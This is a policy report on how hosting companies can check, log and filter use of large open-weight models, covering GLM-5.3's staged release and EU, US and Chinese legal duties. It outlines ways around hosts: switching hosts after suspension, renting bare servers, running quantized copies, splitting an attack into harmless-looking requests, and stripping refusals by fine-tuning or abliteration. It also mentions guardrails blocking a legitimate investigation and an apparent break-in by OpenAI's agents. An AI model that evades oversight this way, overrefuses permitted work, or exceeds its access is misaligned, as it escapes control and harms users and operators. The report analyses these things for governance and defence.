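A developer that has published its weights cannot filter what people ask downloaded copies. But the largest open-weight models need more hardware than most people own, so many users pay a hosting company to run them. The host can apply controls that the developer has given up, for as long as those users keep using its service.

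### Why the largest models run on shared servers

A model with 1.1 trillion weights takes up 2,200 GB at 16 bits per weight and 1,100 GB at 8 bits. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so the 8-bit version needs at least 14 chips. In practice it needs 16, because servers usually hold eight and users' conversations take up memory too. At the early 2025 price of about $200,000 for eight chips, 16 chips cost about $400,000, before electricity and staff.

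Most models of this size are mixtures of experts. GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, has 320 billion weights but uses only 18 billion for each token, according to the hosting company Vultr. This reduces the computation per token, but all the weights have to stay in memory because the next token may use different ones. The hardware is therefore poor value unless many people share it.

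A company can pay much less to use the full GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion weights, through a host than to run it itself. Doubleword and Featherless (*GLM 5.3*, 2026) both list $1.40 per million tokens sent and $4.40 per million generated. At those prices, a company that sends 20 million tokens a day and gets back 2 million would pay $36.80 a day. To run the 8-bit model itself, it would need ten H100s, which in practice means two servers of eight. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, sixteen cost $768 a day, about 21 times as much.

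These costs suggest that most people who use the largest open models go through a host. Nobody can measure the share directly, and download counts are a poor substitute because a host may download a model once and serve thousands of customers. *GLM-5.3*, a blog post by the IT firm noze, reports about 94,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 and about 441,000 of the smaller Flash by 2 September 2026. Size may discourage people from running the larger model themselves, which would fit this gap, but Flash also has a more permissive licence.

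### What a host can do that a repository cannot

| Measure | Repository | Host |
|---|---|---|
| Check customers | can ask for a login and contact details before the download | can verify identity and purpose before opening an account, and again later |
| Log | records who downloaded which file | can record every request and answer |
| Filter | cannot see any requests | can block requests, answers and the use of tools |
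| Limit | can restrict downloads | can cap daily use or reserve risky functions for verified customers |
| Suspend | can stop future downloads | can stop all further use on its servers |

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Z.AI, lists customer checks and usage monitoring by platforms and deployers among the main controls that remain after a model's weights are published. The two work best together, because a request alone often does not show what the user intends. For example, Doubleword's sample code asks GLM-5.3 to audit a collection of software for a type of security flaw and plan the repairs. The software's owner and an attacker could send the same request. A host that has verified its customer can at least ask whether the customer owns the software.

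Hosts earn money from use, so they may have little reason to turn customers away. A developer can try to make checks a condition of hosting. The GLM-5.3 licence, as noze describes it, requires some hosts to pass a Z.AI security review before any commercial use. This requirement applies to companies that sell access to the model or its fine-tuning and whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeds $10 billion in any twelve months. Z.AI decides what the review covers. The clause could influence the largest cloud companies, but it exempts the small hosts that a suspended customer might turn to. Flash has no such clause.

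In the hosted-filter case, the developer could offer its filter to other hosts by contract or make using it a licence condition. If hosts that carry another 40% of all use installed it, the filter would cover 70% of use, up from 30%. But the developer cannot require hosts to install the filter for weights it has already released under a permissive licence.

### Three ways around a host

A customer suspended by one host can move to another. Doubleword's service accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's, so a customer who already uses that format needs to change little more than a web address, an API key and the model's name. If five hosts offer a model and each takes 14 days to notice abuse, someone who moves on after every suspension gets 70 days of use. The hosts could shorten this by warning each other, but they would have to share information about customers, and a falsely accused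 customer would lose access to all of them at once.

A customer can also rent bare machines and load the weights onto them. The company that owns the machines knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long. It can check identities and close accounts, but it normally doesn't see the requests, so it cannot filter them. At the assumed price above, a week on sixteen chips costs $5,376, which would not deter a professional criminal group.

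The cheapest way to avoid relying on a hosting company is to run a smaller version of the model. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists 37 quantized (compressed) derivatives. At 4.5 bits per weight, the full model shrinks to about 424 GB and Flash to about 181 GB, which fits in the memory of an expensive desktop computer. One set of compressed copies of the full model had over 74,000 downloads by 2 September, eight days after publication.

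The framework distinguishes four kinds of people who might misuse a model: ordinary users who rely on published tricks, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to a model developer. Hosting controls are most useful against the first group, who would struggle to run a huge model themselves. The controls no longer help even against this group once a convenient smaller version can do the same harm.

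### How Z.AI released GLM-5.3

A host has the most power before the weights are published, when users cannot take them elsewhere. Z.AI used this period for GLM-5.3 in August 2026 because of the model's cybersecurity capability, which its model card says "developed faster than we expected". The speed may have surprised Z.AI, but the company had specifically trained the model to find security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

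Z.AI reported that its new model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4% for its previous model, GLM-5.2. Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that nobody had independently verified Z.AI's results at the time.

The release then went through these steps:

1. On 14 August, Z.AI announced the model and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. It said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it completed security assessments and strengthened its safeguards.
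2. It opened the hosted model to more users. In its announcement on X, Z.AI said it would expand access beyond the launch partners "through a consistent and responsible process". Only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, written before the weights came out, says that customers could already use the model through Z.AI's programming interface, its coding subscription and its ZCode product.
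3. On 25 August, Z.AI published the weights, three days ahead of its deadline.

The framework describes the first two steps as separate, with vetted partners first and broader access afterwards, but they may have overlapped, since the whole process took only eleven days. Some partners also had a commercial role. The hosting company Qubrid calls itself a launch partner in *GLM-5.3 Is Here* (2026), which it posted on the day of the announcement.

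Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people modify or use the published weights. Its scheme for verified users could therefore restrict only the hosted version from 25 August. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds. That is a real change in practice, but Concordia AI is not a neutral judge because it wrote the framework with Z.AI.

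### Green, yellow or red

The framework appeared after the release and sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | Remaining risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | broadly acceptable, even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | publishes the full weights |
| Yellow | tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take further measures | restricts access, widens it in stages, or hosts the model while it evaluates publication |
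| Red | unacceptable, because the model crosses a set limit in an area such as cyberattacks or biology | suspends the release until it has re-evaluated the model |

The framework cites GLM-5.3 as an example of restricted access but doesn't assign it a zone. For the first eleven days, Z.AI restricted access to the model as the yellow zone requires. After that, anyone could download and alter the weights, which only the green zone clearly permits. Even if a yellow-zone release may end in full publication, as the framework's allowance for staged release arguably implies, the developer still needs grounds to accept the risk of altered copies, because the restrictions that made the risk tolerable stop working once the weights are public.

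Better test results or progress by defenders could have supplied those grounds, but stronger refusals could not, because fine-tuning can undo them. Defenders' progress counts because the framework weighs a model's capability, its likely misusers and the conditions of its use against society's ability to withstand harm. A model can therefore move from yellow to green under the framework while its weights stay the same.

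Z.AI offered some evidence of defensive work, claiming that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, according to Axios. But attackers can exploit a flaw until someone fixes it and users install the fix, so the number of flaws found is weak evidence that eleven days were enough.

The red zone is of little use after publication. If later tests placed GLM-5.3 there, Z.AI could suspend its own service but not the release. The framework then relies on others, such as hosts and platforms, to limit the damage.

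### What hosted use can reveal before publication

Customers try things that testers never thought of. A developer can learn from their requests which jailbreaks work, which legitimate tasks the model refuses and whether it fails in long programming sessions. Security partners can also find out how much the model helps them attack their own systems.

Hosted use is much weaker evidence that misuse will be rare. If none of *n* independent users seriously misuses the model, the true share of serious misusers could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. For example, if reviewers find no serious misuse among 30,000 users of a hosted model, the true share could still be one in 10,000, or 100 people among a million later users. This estimate also assumes that the reviewers miss nothing and that early users resemble later ones, which may not hold because anyone who plans to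 misuse the model and knows the publication date can wait until then.

The logs also describe the model with its refusals and filters in place, so hosted use does not replace adversarial fine-tuning.

Z.AI also tested GLM-5.3 Flash under a code name. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model became popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, before Z.AI identified itself as the developer and published the weights. This probably gave the company a fair picture of ordinary use, unaffected by its reputation. But outside users could not compare the model with its developer's safety claims until they knew who the developer was.

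### Whether a few days give defenders a head start

A hosted stage can also give defenders time to protect themselves. In Commey's (2026) model, presented in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, this works only if defenders finish installing their protection before attackers obtain a comparable model elsewhere and before the developer publishes the weights.

Let *μ* be the rate at which defenders finish, *λ* the rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute, and *τ* the length of the hosted stage in years. If both rates stay constant, the probability of a real head start is

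P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In Commey's baseline, attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, so *λ* is 0.95 per year. If defenders need 30 days on average, *μ* is about 12.2 per year. An eleven-day stage then gives defenders a 30% chance of a head start, and a 90-day stage gives them an 89% chance. The 30-day figure is an assumption, and the model ignores leaks and failed repairs, but the calculation suggests that an eleven-day stage works better for a few organisations that can patch quickly than for the many that cannot.

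A longer stage also keeps the model from defenders who were not selected. In Commey's baseline, ordinary defenders need about 1.43 years on average to find a substitute, longer than sophisticated attackers. After a year of restriction, 61% of these attackers but only 50% of the defenders would have one. Opportunistic attackers, who have few alternatives, would mostly still lack one and would gain most from publication. The case for a longer stage therefore depends on which attackers a developer worries about most. Commey chose these rates for illustration and does not conclude that release is always better.

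### The path that Thinking Machines proposes

Thinking Machines proposed a longer release path in July 2026. A developer would first offer limited hosted access to a model, then monitored access for the general public, and might eventually release the weights. It could offer hosted fine-tuning before releasing the weights. Meanwhile, vetted researchers would get direct access to the model's internals to study how its safeguards fail.

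Hosted fine-tuning would let customers adapt the model to their own data. The provider could then learn whether harmless training weakens the model's refusals and how often people try to remove them, which ordinary hosted use does not reveal. This stage is riskier than offering hosted answers alone because users can change the model's behaviour, but users who lose access do not keep the weights.

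The plans also differ in what triggers the next step. Z.AI announced its publication date while its assessments were still under way. The early announcement helps hosts and defenders prepare, but makes a delay embarrassing if a test goes badly. Thinking Machines wants each step to depend on evidence and says the sequence need not end in publication. *Beyond the Binary* also proposes a tiered approach instead of a single choice between open and closed.

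However, Thinking Machines has not yet settled what evidence should justify a step, what should stop one, or how to measure whether society is ready. Its Inkling model did not follow the full path, since its weights were public at its debut, according to Axios. Its release therefore does not test the proposal, especially for a model with new dangerous capabilities.

The developer in the hosted-filter case should write down its conditions for publishing the weights before the first outsider gets access. It might require that altered weights stay below its fixed risk limit, that partners have repaired the most serious flaws they found, and that someone outside the company has verified both. If any condition is unmet on the planned date, the hosted stage should continue automatically, so that the developer has to justify publication rather than a delay.

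### When a device sends hard requests to the cloud

Some assistants answer simple requests on the device and send harder ones to a larger model on a server. Suppose the laptop manufacturer adds this option and 5% of the 200 million daily requests go to the cloud. The company could filter those 10 million requests. If harmful requests are sent to the cloud at the same rate as others, it would see 1,000 of the 20,000 harmful requests made each day. A misuser can avoid the server by staying offline and accepting weaker answers.

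People choose on-device models partly for privacy, so companies have designed cloud services that they themselves cannot read. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. Apple publishes the server software for inspection and records the hash of every version in a public log.
2. A server proves by attestation which version it is running.
3. The user's device encrypts the request so that only servers running a logged version can read it.
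4. The server answers the request and then deletes it.

Here the user's device checks the company's servers, whereas with on-device systems the company usually checks the user's device. Apple also sends requests through a relay run by another company to hide the device's network address, and it does not let its own staff log in to the servers remotely.

Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's chips inside a sealed environment. After attestation, the user's device connects to it through an encrypted channel. Google says not even its own staff can read the data. In both systems, users must still trust the company that made the hardware, and most will rely on outside researchers to examine the software.

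The same features remove the logs a host would need to investigate abuse. The operator cannot look up who sent a request, and cannot read it later because the server deletes it. A filter can still run inside the sealed environment and block a request without showing it to anyone, but it cannot compare that request with earlier ones the server has deleted. Someone could therefore split an attack into many harmless-looking tasks, and no reviewer could put them together afterwards.

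The operator could let the sealed software count blocked requests and report any account that exceeds, say, ten in a month. This would partly restore the operator's ability to suspend accounts without exposing every conversation. But it would require a lasting link between requests and accounts, which Apple's design deliberately avoids. Users would also have to trust whoever defines a violation.

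For a writing assistant, the privacy is probably worth losing the logs. But a developer that hosts a model to decide whether to publish it needs the logs, at least for the model's most dangerous functions. It should tell early users that it monitors them, and offer a sealed service only once it no longer needs the logs.

### Objections to relying on hosts

Hosting companies can block legitimate requests. In July 2026, guardrails on leading US models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help investigating a break-in by OpenAI's agents, so it used Z.AI's open GLM-5.2 instead. Governments can also interrupt access. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its most advanced models, according to Invezz (2026). Verified accounts would help defenders get past guardrails but would not protect them from government restrictions. An organisation that cannot tolerate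 an interruption should keep a tested open-weight model on hardware it controls, even if it normally uses a better hosted one.

Monitoring also puts users at risk. A company that asks a model to check its software may reveal flaws it hasn't fixed, so a host's logs would be valuable to a thief or a spy. The host can reduce this risk by keeping only flagged requests, deleting them after a fixed period and requiring two people to approve any review. These rules make it harder to detect attacks that are slow or split into parts, and customers can't easily check that the host follows the rules.

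Hosting may also leave a few firms in control of access. Commey notes that controlled access can exclude people through price or eligibility rules, and lists political capture and failures that affect many users at once among the possible losses. Once a model's weights are published, competition reduces this problem, because customers can leave a host that is expensive, intrusive or unreliable. But people who want to misuse the model can leave a strict host just as easily. Governments or developers could prevent this by requiring the same checks everywhere, but that would also make it harder for honest users to escape a bad rule. Uniform checks are therefore easiest to justify when they cover only the few functions that could cause severe harm, and when anyone a host turns away can appeal to someone outside it.

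## Who is legally responsible in each setting

A hosting company's terms bind only its customers, and a consortium's agreement binds only its members. Statutes apply without anyone's agreement, but most of their duties fall on a particular role, such as provider, controller or manufacturer. When several organisations make or run a model, it is often unclear who has that role. The wording of the statute settles some of these questions, but others have only an official interpretation that no court has tested. All three invented cases are set in the EU, which has the most detailed rules.

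### The provider of a general-purpose model

The EU AI Act puts most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider. Article 3 defines a provider as the person or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not users pay.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies these terms when it enforces the Act. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, but the year is probably a mistake for 2025 rather than a sign of a revision.

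Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Suppose the base model in the hospital and laptop cases, with its 8 billion weights, learned from 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, its training used

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

so it is a general-purpose model. If its developer uploaded it to a repository, the developer is the provider and the repository is not.

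A provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU also needs a representative there. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So far, the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

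The Commission can also order a provider to recall a model from the market, but if the weights have already been published, the order could stop only their official distribution.

### What the open-source exemption removes

Article 53(2) of the EU AI Act exempts providers of some open models from the two documentation duties, and Article 54(6) exempts them from appointing a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because published weights reveal little about that data.

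The licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The weights, and information about the model's architecture and use, must be public. In the European Commission's view, a licence fails this test if it limits use to research or requires a further licence above a certain number of users. GLM-5.3's security review for hosts with high revenue might also fail, although Z.AI could argue that the review is a safety measure. The guidelines allow proportionate, non-discriminatory restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, but they also state that a licence should allow use without restrictions other than attribution and similar sharing terms. A developer who adds an acceptable use policy to its licence can therefore argue that it keeps the exemption, but can't be certain that it does.

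The text of the Act excludes models with systemic risk from the exemption. Training a model with 405 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ for such a risk. The exemption rests on the idea that an open model is already transparent, so its provider needs to document it less. But transparency doesn't make a dangerous model safer, and providers of models with systemic risk have to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

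A provider can try to show that its model lacks the capabilities that create systemic risk, but the Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards, such as a hosted filter, as a reason to drop the classification. This is consistent with the results of the removal tests. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office will accept arguments about marginal risk under its code of practice only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. A signatory therefore could not simply point to an equally dangerous model that is already public.

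### When payment ends the exemption

A provider also loses the exemption if it charges for the model, directly or indirectly. The Act's recitals mention this condition, but most of the detail comes from the guidelines. The table applies the guidelines to choices the developer in the hosted-filter case might make.

| Arrangement | Exemption | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Free weights, with an optional paid filter and tools | kept | the weights work without the paid services |
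| Weights that run only with a paid key from the developer's server | lost | users have to pay to make the model work |
| Free for universities, with a fee for companies | lost | this is dual licensing |
| A download gate that collects contact details for marketing | lost | the Commission treats personal data used this way like payment |
| A gate that uses personal data strictly for the model's security | kept | the guidelines allow fair user verification |
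| Paid hosted access before the weights are public | not yet available | Article 53(2) requires public weights |

The last row matters for staged release because a model reaches the market when customers in the EU can first use it through a programming interface. On this reading, a developer that offers hosted access for eleven days and then publishes the weights must meet the full documentation requirements during those eleven days, even if it qualifies for the exemption afterwards.

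The gate can also put the exemption at risk. A developer that collects e-mail addresses to warn users about security faults has a good case for the exemption, but probably not if it also uses the list to advertise its hosted tools.

### When fine-tuning makes someone a provider

The AI Act doesn't state when a person who modifies a model becomes a provider. The European Commission's answer is that this happens if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, it uses a compute test:

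compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used for the original model

If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original figure, a fixed threshold replaces it.

| Original model | Original compute | Threshold for the modifier |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, no systemic risk | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| No systemic risk | unknown | 3.3 × 10²² |
| With systemic risk | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ |
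| With systemic risk | unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore make the test stricter for anyone who modifies its model. If the developer of the 8-billion-weight model did so, someone modifying it could become a provider with about a seventh of the compute otherwise needed.

In the hospital case, if each of the 240,000 records has 2,000 tokens and every hospital trains on all its records once per round, 30 rounds would use 14.4 billion tokens and 6.9 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.3% of the threshold. In the laptop case, training five adapters on 100 million tokens each would use about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 0.01% of the threshold. Quantization adds almost no training. Neither the consortium nor the manufacturer becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model under this test.

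In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) objects that the most dangerous modifications need hardly any compute. An experiment by O'Brien and colleagues supports this objection. They used 305 million tokens when they tried to restore dangerous biological knowledge. The same training on the 8-billion-weight model would take 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 0.006% of the threshold. Removing refusals by abliteration would take even less.

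Compute is only an indicator, so the European Commission could still argue that a modifier who removes a model's safeguards has significantly changed its risk. But a modifier could reasonably rely on the Commission's *General FAQ*, which presents the one-third compute figure almost as a fixed rule and states that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

The test also misses gradual change, because the guidelines have no rule for adding up the work of independent modifiers. Four developers in succession could each add training worth 30% of the original compute, 120% in total, without any of them becoming a provider. A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the change and its training data, but also takes on the systemic-risk duties if those applied to the original model.

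### The hospital case: provider and data controller

Since the hospitals' fine-tuning falls far below the threshold, the base model's developer remains the provider of the general-purpose model. If the consortium instead trained a model from scratch, the European Commission would usually consider the coordinator to be the provider, but the consortium itself could be, depending on the facts. This is an interpretation, and the guidelines give no criteria for choosing between the two. A hospital that published the model under its own name might also be the provider.

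The guidelines count all the compute that updates a model's weights, even when several participants share the training. Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, which is above the 10²³ that indicates a general-purpose model, although twenty equal participants would each have contributed only 2.4 × 10²². For the systemic-risk threshold, the guidelines expressly include the compute used to produce weights that someone later averages. The provider also has to estimate the total before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks if it expects to exceed 10²⁵. This estimate is difficult when strangers can join the run at any time.

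It is unclear whether sending weights to participants places a model on the market. The Act excludes models in research and development before they are placed on the market, so exchanging the 600 copies during training probably doesn't count. Using the model in the wards could, because the guidelines count internal use that affects people's rights as placing it on the market. The legal release may therefore come months after the hospitals first hold a working model.

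The finished summariser is also an AI system with its own provider, who has separate duties. If the hospitals intend it to support diagnosis or treatment, it may be a medical device. This year's amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for such products to 2 August 2028.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), responsibility falls on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. Each hospital is the controller of its own patient records. The coordinator can still be responsible even though it never sees a record. In a 2018 case about notes that Jehovah's Witnesses took while preaching door to door, the Court of Justice held that joint controllers need not all have access to the data.

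If the university institute helps decide what the model is for and which records to use, it is probably a joint controller with the hospitals. If it only runs the software on their instructions, it may be a processor, which has fewer duties. The institute in this case designs the tests and can pause the training, so joint control looks more likely. Joint controllers have to agree who does what, but patients can exercise their rights against any of them.

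It is also unclear whether the weights themselves contain personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data is insignificant. Regulators must judge this case by case. If the finished model can reproduce a record, publishing the weights could disclose health data to anyone, and there would be no practical way to honour a later erasure request. The consortium should therefore complete its extraction tests and legal assessment before it decides whether to publish.

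### The laptop case: updates and liability

The laptop manufacturer is the provider of the writing assistant, which is an AI system, but not of the general-purpose model it uses. However, if the model's developer has clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution, and the manufacturer obtains the model outside the EU and installs it on laptops sold in the EU, the European Commission treats the manufacturer as the provider of the model as well.

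Two other EU laws matter more to a device maker. The Cyber Resilience Act regulates the security of products with digital elements, and the new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for harm from defective products.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act: telling users that they are dealing with AI, and marking generated text |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
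| 2 December 2026 | AI Act: end of the extra time to mark generated text, for systems on the market before 2 August |
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive: deadline for national laws |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: the remaining duties for manufacturers |

The Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available. These duties also cover laptops already sold. If an assistant runs offline, the manufacturer may learn of an attack late, but the 24-hour and 72-hour periods start only when it does.

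From December 2027, the manufacturer must assess the product's security risks before sale and handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer. Where appropriate, security updates should install automatically by default, but owners must be able to postpone them or opt out. This choice supports the policy of offering fixes without disabling an owner's assistant if they decline.

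The regulation also requires manufacturers to separate security fixes from new functions where technically feasible. This is difficult with a language model, because new weights can change every answer. A settings file that switches off one feature fits the rule better.

The regulation defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, but it is still unclear which model faults qualify. A hidden instruction that makes the assistant forward private e-mails fits this definition well. A model's willingness to answer dangerous questions after quantization may not, even though this fault could be more serious.

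The Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The older rules still apply to products placed on the market before then. Victims can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not for a poor summary or lost business. The manufacturer can be liable for a fault that an update introduced, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. If the owner negligently ignored an available fix, a court may reduce the compensation.

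Under this directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service counts as a manufacturer. A company that only uses a modified model does not, so Gomes's claim that deployers of modified models are liable is too broad. The test does not depend on compute, so a business that strips out a model's refusals and sells the result could be liable as a manufacturer without becoming a provider under the AI Act.

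Both laws exempt free and open-source software that its maker supplies outside a commercial activity, but they still apply to a company that builds such software into a product. The laptop manufacturer must check the open model before using it and report any vulnerabilities it finds to the model's maintainer. It is also liable for the resulting damage if the model makes the laptop defective. The Cyber Resilience Act places lighter duties on "stewards", which are organisations, such as foundations, that support open-source software intended for commercial use.

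Open weights fit these exceptions imperfectly. The Cyber Resilience Act defines open-source software by its openly shared source code, but most developers of open-weight models keep their training code private. It is also unclear whether a company acts commercially when it gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services.

### The hosted-filter case: duties on the weights and on the service

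A hybrid developer has to apply each law separately to publishing the weights and to selling the hosted services, because these are different activities. The table covers the case where the weights are free, the paid services are optional, and the model has no systemic risk.

| Law | Published weights | Hosted filter and tools | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | the developer is the provider and probably has the exemption | the developer has any duties for AI systems that it supplies | the roles are settled; the exemption depends on the guidelines |
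| Cyber Resilience Act | probably outside | covered if a product the developer sells needs them to perform one of its functions | open for the weights |
| Product Liability Directive | probably outside if not part of a commercial activity | covered as software | settled for the services only |
| GDPR | depends on whether the weights contain personal data | the developer is the controller of logs it uses for its own purposes | depends on the facts |

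If the developer withholds a module and sells hosted access to the complete model, the complete model is not open. The developer therefore still has documentation duties for it, even though the public weights are exempt.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's hosted service, it may be unclear which of them made the change. The European Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. The customer never holds the weights in this setting, so the developer may remain responsible for the modified version. If the customer downloads the weights and does the training itself, the one-third test applies to the customer.

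For a model with systemic risk, the hosted service would also affect what a hybrid developer can be expected to know. Digital Magazin reports that, according to the AI Office, data on real use can feed into the monitoring that the office's code of practice requires. A hybrid developer has such data only for its hosted customers.

### California, Washington and Beijing

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. As Chae and colleagues note, its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The base model in the hospital and laptop cases used less than 1% of California's threshold. Developers above the threshold have to report critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model. Those with annual revenue over $500 million also have to publish a framework for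 managing catastrophic risks. The statute has no exemption for open weights. Sharing a model primarily to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so federated training rounds would probably fall outside the duty to publish a transparency report, much as they do in the EU.

The US federal government has no general licensing rule for open weights. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary government testing of advanced models before release. On 4 August, officials told companies that open-weight models would be exempt, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports the same exemption. The evidence comes from unnamed sources because the White House has not published the framework.

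The exemption may not last. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) describes it as applying "at least for now", and Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing US press reports, adds that a leap in capability could bring open-weight models under review later. Also in August, the White House left open-weight AI off its list of 15 critical technologies, according to Stan's *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (2026). The list shows the White House's priorities but does not permit or forbid any release.

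Export controls could still matter. The June order on Anthropic's models was an export control that required a licence for any foreign person to use two of them, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It is disputed whether using a model on someone else's server is an export.

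US export regulations generally do not cover technology or software that someone has published without restrictions on further distribution. The natural reading is that this exclusion applies to openly published weights, but not to a new checkpoint that a US coordinator sends to a foreign hospital during training, since nobody has published that version. Whether the coordinator needs a licence to send it would depend on the model, the country and the recipient. A consortium with members abroad should check whether it needs one before the first training round.

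China's binding rules focus on services. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in China, and exclude research and development that does not reach the public. China's AI Safety Governance Framework supplements these rules as guidance. Version 2.0, published in September 2025 and since followed by version 3.0, warned that flaws in an open model can pass to the models built on it. The framework therefore addresses derivatives more directly than the one-third test does, but it has no comparable rule on who is responsible for them.

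### Rules that assume one developer and one finished model

Several of these rules work poorly for federated and hybrid systems because they depend on identifying a single responsible organisation or assessing a single version. The entries below are judgements about how each rule works in practice.

| Rule | Assumes one developer | Assumes one finished model |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, duties of a model's provider | mostly, though the provider can be a consortium | no, the duties follow the model through its life |
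| AI Act guidelines, one-third test | yes, for each change | yes, it compares one change with one original |
| GDPR | no, it allows joint controllers | no |
| Cyber Resilience Act | mostly, it looks for the product's manufacturer | partly, it requires an assessment before sale and updates afterwards |
| Product Liability Directive | no, several parties can each owe full compensation | partly, but it covers later updates |
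| SB 53 | yes | partly, a substantially modified model needs a new report |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the same limitation in its rules on internal organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider of a model with systemic risk must assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Under its management's supervision, the provider must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company's board can do this, but a consortium of 21 organisations has no common board unless its members create one, and no member can order another to provide staff.

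The consortium can name one member as the provider and give it the necessary powers and budget. That makes it easier for a regulator to know whom to deal with, but the Commission can still decide that another member, or the consortium as a whole, is the provider. The members also cannot use a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person under the Product Liability Directive. They can only agree how to divide the cost among themselves.
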